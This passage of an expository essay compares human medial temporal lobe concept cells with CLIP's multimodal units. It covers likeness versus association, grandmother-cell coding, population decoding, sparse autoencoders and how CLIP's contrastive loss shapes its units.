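Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that patients in the study saw each photograph only once and that a threshold of two standard deviations is low, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the regions on the map look arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside, and that the responses come too late to reflect perception. They also argue that even if a neuron's responses match a region of the map, the relationships between the people could still determine those responses.

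The worry about false positives is reasonable, because a large minority of the 155 neurons could be spurious. The initial test had a 5% false alarm rate, so about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would have passed it by chance. The two-standard-deviation rule would have removed only some of these, since at least one of 50 celebrities will often be that far above the mean by chance. For comparison, De Falco and colleagues required a response five standard deviations above the firing rate before the picture appeared.

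Still, showing each photograph once is less of a problem for finding a neuron's preferred people, where each celebrity's average came from ten photographs, than for the map, where every point is a single showing. Even on the map, false positives should scatter. The regions covered only about 2 to 10% of it, so two celebrities chosen at random would seldom fall in the same region, and chance responses can't easily explain why the preferred faces of 42 neurons clustered.

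The regions' odd shapes are weak evidence either way. t-SNE distorts distances to fit thousands of dimensions onto a flat map, so a compact group of similar faces could have an irregular outline. Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis with distances in the full network and got similar results. They also found that changing the map's settings and the amount of smoothing had little effect on the number of feature neurons. Weak responses inside a region and strong ones outside it are a better reason to doubt that the regions are real, though showing each image only once would produce some of these even if they were.

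Arruda and Quian Quiroga's objection about timing uses the wrong figure. They cite 438 milliseconds, the latency of the neurons that responded to a single person. The feature neurons responded after 264 milliseconds, and the neurons that followed conceptual association responded after 387. This order fits Cao and colleagues' proposal that the MTL first represents what a face looks like and then who the person is.

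An early response doesn't show that a neuron codes appearance. The neurons in the 2016 association study responded after an average of 253 milliseconds, slightly sooner than the feature neurons, which took 264. The two teams estimated latency differently, so the small gap means little, but a response at 264 milliseconds is clearly not too early to reflect an association.

### Faces that nobody knew

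Cao and colleagues showed ten patients photographs of 144 strangers to test whether knowledge of the celebrities could explain the results. If a neuron codes a region of the map, it should also respond to strangers whose faces fall within that region. Of the 146 feature neurons that they could test, 26 had regions containing some of the new faces. These neurons fired more for strangers inside their region than for those outside it. The difference was significant but small, at 0.18 standard deviations.

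In another experiment, six patients judged how trustworthy or dominant 300 computer-generated faces looked. The researchers built the map from the settings used to generate the faces, not from a face network. They found regions for 61 of 658 neurons, more than expected by chance. These were different neurons, so the experiment didn't test a prediction about the original ones, but it produced the same kind of result with faces of no real person.

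Cao and colleagues also reanalysed a public dataset of responses to famous or familiar faces and again found some neurons that followed likeness, some that followed association and some that followed both. This partly answers the objection that the result depends on one set of recordings in which each photograph was shown only once.

Association could still play some part in the responses to strangers, because a stranger who looks like a celebrity may remind the patient of that celebrity. The same explanation would then have to apply to the generated faces, and visual likeness would still trigger the response. The evidence that some MTL neurons respond to similar-looking faces is fairly good, but the 41% figure is much less secure because it depends on a lenient threshold and one set of celebrities.

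Cao and colleagues showed only faces, and written names would provide a sharper test. A neuron that codes association should often respond when the patient reads the names of its preferred celebrities, whereas a feature neuron should not.

The same test matters for the 2005 results because a face network represents different photographs of one person similarly. A feature neuron could therefore pass the invariance test if the other pictures included nobody with a similar face. Only eight of the 2005 units also responded to a name.

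### Objects and categories

Visual likeness may matter for objects as well as faces. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, repeated the design with 500 photographs from 50 categories and a network trained to recognise objects. They analysed 874 neurons from 15 patients and found regions for 89 of them (10%). Of the 82 neurons that responded to several categories, 45 (55%) responded to categories that shared a region.

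Some neurons responded to a few pictures from each of several categories but not to the rest. The responses of others matched the network's map of the pictures when it disagreed with the category labels. For example, the network placed an indoor scene labelled "apple" among pictures of chairs in rooms, and a neuron that responded to chairs also responded to that scene. The researchers conclude that visual likeness can explain why MTL neurons often seem to respond to categories.

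The apple example doesn't separate look from meaning, however. The picture showed a room, so a neuron that codes rooms or furniture would have responded too. Look and meaning are generally harder to separate for objects than for faces. A face network can place two unconnected people close together, but a network trained to name objects tends to group things of the same kind, so its map partly reflects meaning.

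The strongest evidence for categories comes from Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*. They showed 25 patients ten pictures from each of ten categories, including birds, insects, fruit and furniture. For each picture, they listed the firing of every unit in a region, not just the responsive ones, and then measured how similar the lists were.

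Lists for pictures from the same category were more alike in every region of the MTL. A program that grouped the lists from the amygdala recovered the ten categories almost perfectly, though it placed one computer among the musical instruments. It also grouped fruit with other food. The categories still appeared when the researchers used only units that had not responded to any picture by the usual criterion, so small changes in firing carry information that a search for strong responses misses.

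Individual units were much more selective. Of the hippocampal units that responded to any of the 100 pictures, 57% responded to only one. A topic can therefore be detectable in the activity of a large group of units even if no single unit codes for it.

To check that the categories didn't reflect only appearance, Reber and his co-authors compared the pictures using four measures of image similarity, and found that none grouped the pictures by category. But these measures again use low-level image properties. Birds resemble other birds in shape, which a pixel comparison can miss but a network trained to recognize objects will detect. The 2025 study of objects makes this limitation more important, though it doesn't show that visual likeness explains the 2019 results.

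### Graded responses

The results for linked pictures suggest that a neuron either responds fully or hardly at all. A neuron could instead respond more strongly to pictures that are closer in meaning to its preferred subject. Researchers call a plot of this relationship a semantic tuning curve.

Karkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, designed an experiment to look for such curves. A computer analysed a neuron's spikes during the session and chose new pictures based on their similarity in meaning to pictures that had already activated the neuron. The team could therefore test many close neighbours of a preferred subject, which an ordinary set of 100 assorted pictures rarely includes.

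Concept cells gave graded responses, which fell off most steeply in the hippocampus. Across the whole population, a model that placed each subject in a continuous space of meaning predicted firing better than models based on categories or on networks of linked concepts.

This seems to contradict Rey and colleagues' 2018 study, which found nearly equal responses to linked pictures and almost none to the rest. Both results can be true if the curves are steep, because a session with 14 pictures would then mostly contain subjects close to the top of a neuron's curve or far down it. Most of the electrodes in the 2018 study were in the hippocampus, where the curves are steepest.

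*Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* (Reber, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) provides less convincing support for graded responses. For 211 units that responded to at least four pictures, the researchers ranked the pictures by firing rate and interpreted the decline from the first to the fourth as a semantic tuning curve. Ranking them this way would produce some decline even if a neuron responded equally to all four, because spike counts vary by chance.

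Visual likeness can also confound graded responses. Things that are close in meaning often look alike, as a lemon and an orange do, so a response that declines smoothly with distance in meaning could partly reflect differences in appearance. Pairs such as Leslie Nielsen and an aeroplane are more useful because they are linked but look completely different.

### The people around Donald Trump

Goh and colleagues report that the Trump unit activates most strongly for Trump and less strongly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its most negative activations are for subjects including the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem and the video game *Fortnite*.

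In the chart comparing people giving speeches, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King Jr are at the low end, and Hillary Clinton, Bannon, Pence and Trump are at the high end. Clinton's position suggests that the unit doesn't just represent Trump's allies. She ran against him in 2016, and rivals often appear together in news captions.

The landscape matches some results from human neurons better than others. Karkowski and colleagues found tuning curves that also have a peak and slopes. The 2018 results look more like a plateau, where a neuron responds about as strongly to an associate as to anyone else it prefers, whereas the CLIP neuron responds far more strongly to Trump than to Pence.

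Goh and colleagues say the heights in the chart follow an informal intuition about how closely people are associated. They did not collect ratings or calculate a score. De Falco and colleagues' web score would be easy to apply to the 11 people in the chart, but so few people would give only a rough estimate of the correlation.

The web score would suit CLIP particularly well, because CLIP learned associations that many people have put online in pictures and captions. The unit for Hitler also responds to German food, and one for immigration responds to Latin America. Another unit responds to images of the word "terrorism" and to images of the word "Islam", which shows that CLIP also picks up common prejudices.

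Patients have many associations that no caption records. In the 2016 study, for example, one neuron linked a patient's relatives with celebrities, and it is hard to see how anyone else could have predicted which celebrities belonged with which relative. CLIP's units have no equivalent of these private links. The fairest comparison would use pairs for which a patient's ratings and the web score disagree. If the 2016 results are right, the responses of human neurons should match the ratings, while those of CLIP's units should match the web score.

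### The control that CLIP lacks

Some of the ranking could reflect appearance. Like Trump, Pence and Bannon are older white men who often wear suits. The two people at the low end of the chart, Mandela and King, were both black. The photographs of speeches keep the setting similar, but not the speakers' age, sex, skin colour or clothes.

Visual likeness can't explain all of the Trump unit's responses. It responds to "Make America Great Again" hats and to references to "The Wall", Trump's planned barrier on the Mexican border, neither of which resembles his face. But this doesn't show whether it responds to Mike Pence because he is associated with Trump or because he looks like him. A unit can respond to a slogan because of its meaning and to a face because of its appearance, especially in a network that combines many visual patterns.

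The missing control is a set of pictures in which likeness and association vary separately, as in Cao and colleagues' table for the 62 neurons. For the Trump unit, it could include strangers with his build and hairstyle and associates who look very different from him, such as his wife, Melania. The likeness scores could come from a face network and the association scores from the web. CLIP's activations don't vary between showings of the same picture, so the test would avoid the main weakness of the human version, and researchers could use thousands of faces instead of 500.

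Later work on CLIP doesn't appear to have included this control. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt measured how units affect the model's output, and Bu and Gandelsman separated the paths by which a unit contributes to it. Neither study tested whether the people who activate a unit are linked or merely look alike.

Researchers could remove facial likeness by showing the Trump unit images of written names, both of Trump's associates and of politicians with no connection to him. They would need to choose the names carefully, because CLIP's responses depend partly on spelling. Goh and colleagues found a unit for angels that also responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The name "Pence" could also confuse the result, because it is a word for coins.

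## Deciding whether one unit or many carry the concept

CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it recognises. Goh and colleagues give the example of Mike Pence, whom the model represents partly through weak activation of the Trump unit. Neuroscientists have long argued about whether the brain also represents people with combinations of neurons or has neurons that each stand for one person.

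In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland define a localist code as one in which each thing has its own unit. They define a distributed code as one in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

The same units can be a localist code for one set of things and a distributed code for another. In a 1981 model of reading, one layer has a unit for each letter in each position, and the next has a unit for each word. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because "time" activates four letter units, each of which also helps to spell other words. Similarly, CLIP's Trump unit could be localist for Trump and part of a distributed code for Pence.

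### Why one neuron per person is unlikely

In the most extreme version of the grandmother-cell idea, a single neuron codes for Jennifer Aniston and no other neuron does. If that were true, researchers would almost never have found such a neuron. An average session in the 2006 sparsity study had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each picture had one neuron among a billion in the MTL, we would expect 42 × 88 / 1,000,000,000 responses per session, or one in about 270,000 sessions, but the actual sessions had about eight responsive units each.

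Few people ever defended the idea that a single cell carries a concept. Even in Jerome Lettvin's full story, the surgeon has to destroy several thousand cells to erase the patient's concept of their mother.

A more plausible version gives Aniston many neurons, all of them dedicated to her. No recording session is long enough to confirm this, but there is a limit on how many dedicated neurons each thing can have. If every neuron responds to exactly one of $U$ things, the average thing activates a fraction $1/U$ of the neurons. Plaut and McClelland apply this to the low end of the 2006 estimate, 0.2%:

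$$U = \frac{1}{0.002} = 500$$

People recognise at least 10,000 things, so most neurons would have to respond to more than one. This isn't quite a proof, because patients mostly saw things they knew well, and more neurons may respond to familiar things. For each neuron to respond to only one of 10,000 things, the things shown in the sessions would need about 20 times as many neurons as the average thing.

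Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, argue against calling these neurons grandmother cells, though they concede that the responses are sparse and abstract enough that one could in principle do so. Plaut and McClelland report the group's estimate that a familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 MTL neurons, or two million cells, and that each cell may respond to 50 to 150 things. Zimmer (2009) gives lower figures from the same group, of about a million cells for each image and a few dozen images for each cell. Both sets of figures describe a sparse distributed code, in which a small set of neurons represents each thing and the sets overlap.

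The number of concepts a neuron responds to also depends on how finely one divides them. The *Star Wars* neuron that Goh and colleagues matched with a CLIP unit responded to Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who could count as two concepts or equally as one, the Jedi.

### Bowers's defence and the replies

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, defended localist coding in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). His version concerns only familiar things. He later summarised it in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. On this view, a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category and may respond less strongly to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

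Bowers judges a neuron by what it codes for, which can be narrower than what it responds to. In the reading model, the input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue", but the second unit still codes only for "blue". Likewise, a neuron could respond to Lisa Kudrow but code only for Aniston. The estimate that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 things therefore doesn't refute Bowers's view.

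However, the threshold works only if the other responses are weaker. Rey and colleagues' neuron responded about equally to Leslie Nielsen and the two aeroplane pictures, so no threshold on its firing could separate him from them. Bowers could say that the neuron codes for a broader category that includes all three, but if any set of linked things can count as one category, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

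Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They think he must mean where the network stores its knowledge. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections of one unit, and without that unit the model no longer treats "time" as a word. Recordings of activity don't show where knowledge is stored, because many units can be active at once whether it is stored in the connections of one unit or of many.

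Critics of the idea that one neuron carries each concept also ask which things would get a neuron. Nobody can have one for a piece of toast seen once at breakfast, so there would have to be a neuron for toast in general. But that neuron couldn't explain how people tell one piece of toast from another. Bowers replied that a person needs a neuron only for what that person can identify, such as tulips in general, and that neurons at other levels of the visual system may supply the details of a particular tulip.

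This answers the objection that the brain would run out of neurons, but it makes the localist account partly distributed. Collins and Jin (2006) had reached a similar position in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, where they calculated that grandmother cells could store information efficiently, provided that other cells with a distributed code work alongside them.

Another of Plaut and McClelland's objections matters more for the comparison with CLIP. Bowers's theory is about how people recognise faces, words and objects by sight, but concept cells are in the MTL. H.M.'s perception survived the loss of much of that region, so concept cells probably aren't responsible for that recognition, however selective they are.

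Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, think the labels "distributed", "localist" and "grandmother-cell" cause problems. They place these codes on one continuum and recommend measuring sparseness instead of choosing between them. They also expect codes to be distributed in early sensory areas and sparser and more invariant in higher areas.

### What would separate the two positions

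The obvious experiment is to destroy every neuron that responds to Aniston. The patient should lose only the concept of Aniston if those neurons are dedicated to her, but other concepts should suffer too if the code is distributed. Nobody could do this to a patient, and the result might not settle much because the code is so sparse. If each concept used a random 0.5% of the neurons, removing Aniston's would remove only 0.5% of the Eiffel Tower's, and the patient would hardly notice. The concept of Kudrow might suffer more, but Bowers also expects some overlap between similar things, so that might not distinguish the two views either.

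A more practical test would be to look for a single neuron that responds equally strongly to two familiar things the patient doesn't connect. A distributed code predicts many such neurons, while Bowers's theory predicts none. The two single units from 2005 that responded to two subjects don't settle this, because the team didn't measure whether the patients linked the subjects.

Researchers can also use decoding, which means training a program to identify what a patient is seeing from the activity of many neurons. They can then test whether the program still works without the neurons that respond strongly. If it does, the remaining neurons also carry information about what the patient sees, but the brain may not use that information. Bowers makes this point about decoding in general, agreeing with critics of a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao.

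Chang and Tsao found that about 200 neurons in monkeys jointly coded human faces, and concluded that there were no cells for individual people. Bowers objects that the monkeys had never seen those people, so no theory predicts dedicated cells for them. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale argue that the test has to use familiar things.

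### Who is on screen

Gerken, Darcher and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity in the human medial temporal lobe*. They recorded 2,286 single units and multi-units from 29 patients who watched all 83 minutes of the film *500 Days of Summer*. The researchers labelled every frame for the main characters, the setting and the cuts between shots.

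To find responsive units, the researchers compared each unit's firing in the second after a character appeared with its firing in the second before. Only 46 units, or 2%, responded to Summer, the female lead. They then trained a neural network to tell whether she was visible in each frame, using the spikes of all the units within 800 milliseconds of the frame, before or after.

They scored the network with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

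$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of frames the network got right and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Summer is in about half of the frames, so $p_e$ is about 0.5. Her score of 0.31 therefore means the network was right about 66% of the time, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

Neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical, so scores can be spuriously high when such frames fall in both the training and test sets. When the researchers split the frames at random, the score for Summer was 0.99, presumably because the network could recognise the moment in the film. The score of 0.31 comes from a split with gaps of at least 32 seconds between the two sets.

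The network did about as well with only the unresponsive units, and worse with only the responsive ones. The pattern was reversed for camera cuts. Over half of the units in the parahippocampal cortex responded to cuts, and leaving out responsive units hurt performance. Gerken and colleagues conclude that the MTL uses a population code for characters, while particular neurons signal the cuts.

The result for characters depends partly on the sizes of the two groups, because there were nearly 50 times as many unresponsive units as responsive ones. With equal numbers of units, the two groups did about equally well within each region, but the responsive units did clearly better when the researchers pooled all the regions. A responsive unit may therefore carry more information about Summer than a typical unresponsive one.

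The researchers also ranked the units by how much they contributed to a simpler decoder. Using only the top 500 gave a score of 0.38, better than using the whole population. In five such rankings, 78 units were in the top 500 every time, compared with about one expected if the rankings were unrelated. The rankings came from overlapping parts of the film, which would inflate the agreement. Few of the 78 units were among those that responded to Summer's appearance.

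A unit would count as unresponsive here if it fired while Summer stayed on screen but not when she appeared. So would a unit that fired in fewer than a third of the periods around her appearances, however selective it was. The decoder may also have relied on things that often appeared with Summer, such as certain settings or other characters.

The researchers built the population by combining units from different patients, aligning the recordings with the film. Each patient contributed between 30 and 137 units. When the researchers used one patient's units at a time, the score for Summer exceeded 0.2 in only four patients and was near zero in some.

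Bowers's complaint about unfamiliar faces also applies to this study. Gerken and colleagues chose the film because its actors were not well known in Germany, and most of the patients had never seen them. They suggest this as a reason so few units responded to the characters. The study gives good evidence that MTL populations carry information about people on screen, but little evidence about how those populations represent someone the patient has known for years.

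### Words in a story

Spoken words avoid that problem because everybody knows them. Franch and colleagues (2026) recorded hundreds of neurons in the human hippocampus while people listened to stories. According to the study's abstract, individual neurons responded most to words from several unrelated categories of meaning, but the neurons' joint activity still indicated what a word meant.

To test this, the researchers compared the neurons' responses with word embeddings. Words with similar embeddings tended to produce similar patterns across the neurons. This held for models such as BERT, which gives "bank" a different embedding in a sentence about rivers than in one about money. It held less well for Word2Vec, which ignores context, according to *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, the University of Oxford's announcement of a talk on the work. Words with several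 meanings also produced more varied responses. Some words very close in meaning produced patterns that differed more than expected, possibly to prevent confusion.

Yan and Hayden (2026) call this polysemanticity, a term from AI research, because each neuron responds to many unrelated words. This is harder to reconcile with Bowers's theory than the film study is. Sound may explain some of the mixture, though, because words with unrelated meanings can sound alike. *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus* (Puffay, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from ten patients listening to podcasts. Some hippocampal neurons mainly tracked the acoustics of speech, and others mainly tracked linguistic information.

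The story results also seem at first to conflict with the findings on concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues describe neurons that respond to a few related things, no matter how the patient encounters them. In the stories, neurons responded to many unrelated words, and their response to a word changed with the sentence. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* describes the response to a word in a sentence as a weighted sum of the pattern for that word and the patterns for the words that modify it.

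Concept cell experiments select the few neurons that respond strongly to isolated pictures, often of people who matter to the patient. The story experiments include neurons that such a search would miss, and look for small changes in firing during continuous speech. Very selective units can coexist with categories spread across the population, since Reber and colleagues' 2019 study found both in the same recordings.

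Another possibility is that concept cells signal the same person in every setting while other neurons signal the setting. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, report that separate populations of neurons work together when people remember an item in its context. To test whether this division explains the story results, researchers would have to screen patients for concept cells and then record the same cells while the patients hear a story about the people those cells respond to.

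### How CLIP combines its units

CLIP shows how a model can have a few striking units and still represent most things with combinations of units. OpenAI reports that the model can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. The researchers searched for a San Francisco unit and didn't find one. They also couldn't explain the recognition as a sum of units for simpler ideas, such as "California" and "city".

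Some combinations of units are easier to understand. A unit that mainly responds to jails helps CLIP represent the feeling of being persecuted, and one that responds most strongly to question marks helps it represent curiosity.

Goh and colleagues also tested how well a few units can classify photographs. They trained a sparse linear probe, a classifier that scores each category by a weighted sum of unit activations, with most of the weights forced to zero. The probe sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories using an average of three units per category. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

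Goh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor score for a classifier, but it is remarkable for three units. It doesn't mean that the units are localist for the categories. A dog unit counts as evidence for Siberian huskies, miniature pinschers and Border collies, so the probe needs other units to tell the breeds apart.

### Directions instead of units

OpenAI suggests that CLIP may represent San Francisco as a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each unit. The sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its weight, can be high for San Francisco even if no single unit's activation is high. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest.

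Goh and colleagues found some evidence that directions in CLIP's activation space carry meaning. They took the activations for an image of the word "king", subtracted those for "man" and added those for "woman". In some cases the result matched "queen", provided they left out units that respond to spelling. They also found that a combination of the units that respond to Russia on a map responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that American white nationalists have used as a symbol.

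Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction. A layer of 2,560 units has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. These interfere with each other a little, which does little harm if few concepts occur in the same picture. Each unit then belongs to many directions and looks polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the directions. It turns the activations $x$ into a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

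$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + b) \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping the features sparse. After training, each column of $D$ is a learned direction.

Learned directions seem to be more selective than CLIP's units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored both by how similar their activating images were according to a separate image model. The learned directions scored higher, and the size and sparsity of the autoencoder mattered most. But this score depends on how alike the images look, so a unit that responded to Halle Berry's face, a drawing of her and her written name would score poorly.

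Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on the final encodings of pictures and captions in CLIP and similar models. Most of the features they found, which are directions in the embedding space, were active mainly for pictures or mainly for captions. A direction can therefore be selective for a subject without responding to it in every form. These results don't cover images of written names, which go through the image encoder.

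The 2026 labelling studies don't settle the matter for CLIP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared units with trained features only in language models, and Colin and colleagues extracted features from CLIP but didn't compare them with single units. Goh and colleagues had the impression that CLIP's units are easier to interpret than random directions, but that doesn't settle it either, because learned directions are far from random.

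### A neuron, a unit or a direction?

A concept cell is a single neuron that researchers happened to record, so its natural counterpart in CLIP is a single unit. A learned direction comes from a search that rewards sparse responses, so comparing it with a single neuron would make CLIP look more selective for reasons that have little to do with the model. A direction is more fairly compared with a pattern across many neurons, like those in the story experiments. Researchers could in principle train a sparse autoencoder on a patient's neurons too, but 30 to 137 units are very few for that.

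A direction may be a better comparison than a single unit for how the MTL carries a concept. Perhaps a million or more neurons respond to Jennifer Aniston, and other brain areas presumably receive signals from many of them at once. A CLIP unit has no comparable set of near-copies in its layer. The layer also has far fewer units than there are things for CLIP to recognise, so concepts have to share units, whereas the MTL has about a billion neurons and can use a million for one actress.

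A CLIP unit also differs in kind from a neuron, because it is a channel that repeats one calculation at every position in the image, while a neuron is a single cell. Plaut and McClelland list further differences between real neurons and the units in standard network models: the brain has separate cells for exciting and inhibiting other cells, the shape of a neuron's branches affects how it combines its inputs, and firing uses energy. The brain therefore has a reason to keep most neurons quiet, but nothing in CLIP's training objective gives a similar reason to keep most units inactive.

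Plaut and McClelland don't think a good model needs units that behave like individual neurons. They care more about whether things that produce similar patterns of activity in the brain also produce similar patterns in the model. Researchers can test this in CLIP by comparing its activity with brain scans, even though scans can't detect a single concept cell.

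## Comparing how the responses are learned

A neuron and a CLIP unit could respond to the same photographs, drawings and names but have learned to do so in very different ways. CLIP learned its responses by matching pictures with captions billions of times. Neurons in patients have gained new responses within half an hour, after the patient saw a person and a place together a few times.

### How CLIP learns from captions

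Radford and colleagues started with untrained encoders. At each training step, a program takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions, encodes them, and calculates the similarity between every picture and every caption. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between picture $i$ and caption $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their encodings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. These similarities form an $N \times N$ table with the true pairs on the diagonal.

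The contrastive loss is a number that is low when each entry on the diagonal is much higher than the others in its row and column:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The fraction on the left is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for picture $i$, and the fraction on the right is the probability it assigns to the correct picture for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters.

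Here is an invented batch of three pairs, with $\tau = 0.1$:

| | "Trump speaks in Ohio" | "Our cat asleep" | "Eiffel Tower at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of Trump | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of the tower | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Dividing the first row by $\tau$ gives 3, 1 and 2, so the probability of the right caption for Trump's photograph is $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^2)$, or 0.67. The first column gives the probability of the right picture for his caption, which is $e^3/(e^3+e^0+e^2)$, or 0.71. The loss is the average negative logarithm of all six such probabilities, and it comes to 0.29, compared with 1.10 for random guessing.

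If the similarity between Trump's photograph and its caption rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the two probabilities rise to 0.94 and 0.95, and the loss falls to 0.18. The program calculates small changes to both encoders' weights that would lower the loss, applies them, and moves on to the next batch. Each of CLIP's batches contained 32,768 pairs, and training went through all 400 million pairs 32 times.

### Why a name rewards a shared feature

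Suppose that a photograph, a caricature and a picture of a campaign sign all have captions that include "Trump". The shared name probably gives the encodings of the three captions something in common. The pictures have very little in common at the pixel level, but the loss rewards the image encoder for any feature that is high for all three. Goh and colleagues make a similar argument starting from the text encoder. Language models tend to learn topic features, so either CLIP's text encoder had to lose these or its image encoder had to develop visual counterparts.

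Printed names also help CLIP more directly when captions repeat words visible in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) studies such captions. If a sign in a photograph and the photograph's caption both include "Trump", reading the sign helps CLIP find the caption, whoever is in the photograph. The paper mainly examines LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-caption pairs. The collection's makers used CLIP to filter the pairs, so it is not an independent guide to OpenAI's own data.

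The loss explains why CLIP as a whole connects a person's face, caricature and name, but it does not require a single unit to respond to all three. Three separate units, one for each kind of picture, could contribute the same thing to the final encoding. CLIP may use one unit for all three simply because that takes fewer of the layer's units.

The loss also rewards CLIP for telling pictures of the same person apart. If two pictures of Trump are in the same batch, each one's caption counts as wrong for the other. A name that occurred in 20,000 of the 400 million captions would appear at least twice in about half of all batches. The loss therefore favors representing the setting and the activity as well as the person.

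### Which people get a unit

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. They also found units for Jesus Christ, Adolf Hitler and Lady Gaga, but the people represented vary between models. The researchers think that whether a model develops a unit for someone depends partly on chance, partly on how common the person is in the training data, and partly on how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a unit for Hillary Clinton, to whom several units respond weakly.

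OpenAI collected CLIP's training data in a way that made famous names common. Radford and colleagues looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, which included the titles of Wikipedia articles that attracted enough searches. They took up to 20,000 pairs for each term. This limit should have reduced the differences in how often very famous people's names appeared, although Trump's name would also have appeared in pairs found through other terms, such as "president".

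How common something is in the data doesn't seem to fully explain which units a model learns. Every model had a unit for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom. Goh and colleagues suggest that a unit for a natural larger group may cover its members, as a Europe unit can cover the United Kingdom. They did not report how many captions named each person or place, so the link with prevalence is an impression rather than a measurement. Researchers could test it by training several CLIP-like models on public data and counting the names in the captions.

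CLIP can recognise many people who have no unit of their own. When Radford and colleagues gave RN50x4 a list of 100 celebrities, it chose the right name for 52.8% of photographs. With 2,000 names to choose from, it was right for 37.3%, compared with 0.05% for random guessing.

### Is matching necessary?

Goh and colleagues also looked at an earlier version of the model that had learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them with pictures. They say in a note that its features "seem pretty similar". They give no counts, but the similarity suggests that multimodal units don't depend on the contrastive loss used for matching. OpenAI chose matching because it was faster. A model that predicted captions word by word learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than one that predicted which words a caption contained, in any order. Switching from the second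 method to matching made learning another four times faster.

All these models learned to process images from captions, but *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a system whose image encoder, BEIT, had learned only from pictures and whose language model, GPT-J, had learned only from text. Only the connection between them, a single table of weights, had learned from captioned pictures. It converts BEIT's output for each picture into 196 lists of numbers, which GPT-J processes as if they were words to write a caption.

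The researchers first checked whether this connection already translated pictures into words. They found the words closest to its output and scored how well these described the pictures. The words described the pictures no better than words chosen using random numbers, so the translation had to happen inside GPT-J.

The researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the first noun in a caption, then worked out which words each unit's output made more likely. One unit responded to horses in pictures and made words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. Switching off the 6,400 units with the highest estimated contributions, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers had little effect.

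Units that link pictures with words can therefore exist in a network that learned only from text. But "multimodal" here means that a picture activates the unit and the unit promotes related words. The experiments used photographs of everyday scenes, so they don't show whether these units would respond to a particular person's photograph, drawing and printed name. Training the connection also required captioned pictures, so the system as a whole still learned from examples of pictures and words together.

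People seem to need such examples too. Schwettmann and colleagues cite a 2011 study of patients who gained their sight through surgery. The patients could not immediately recognise by sight objects they knew by touch, but they learned to within days.

### A relative at the Eiffel Tower

*Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2015) provides the most direct evidence of learning in human MTL neurons. The researchers taught 14 patients to associate people with places. They first showed about 105 pictures in a screening session, then chose pairs, usually of a person and a landmark, in which a neuron responded to one picture but not the other. For each pair, they cut the person out of the photograph and placed them in front of the landmark, as if the person had visited it.

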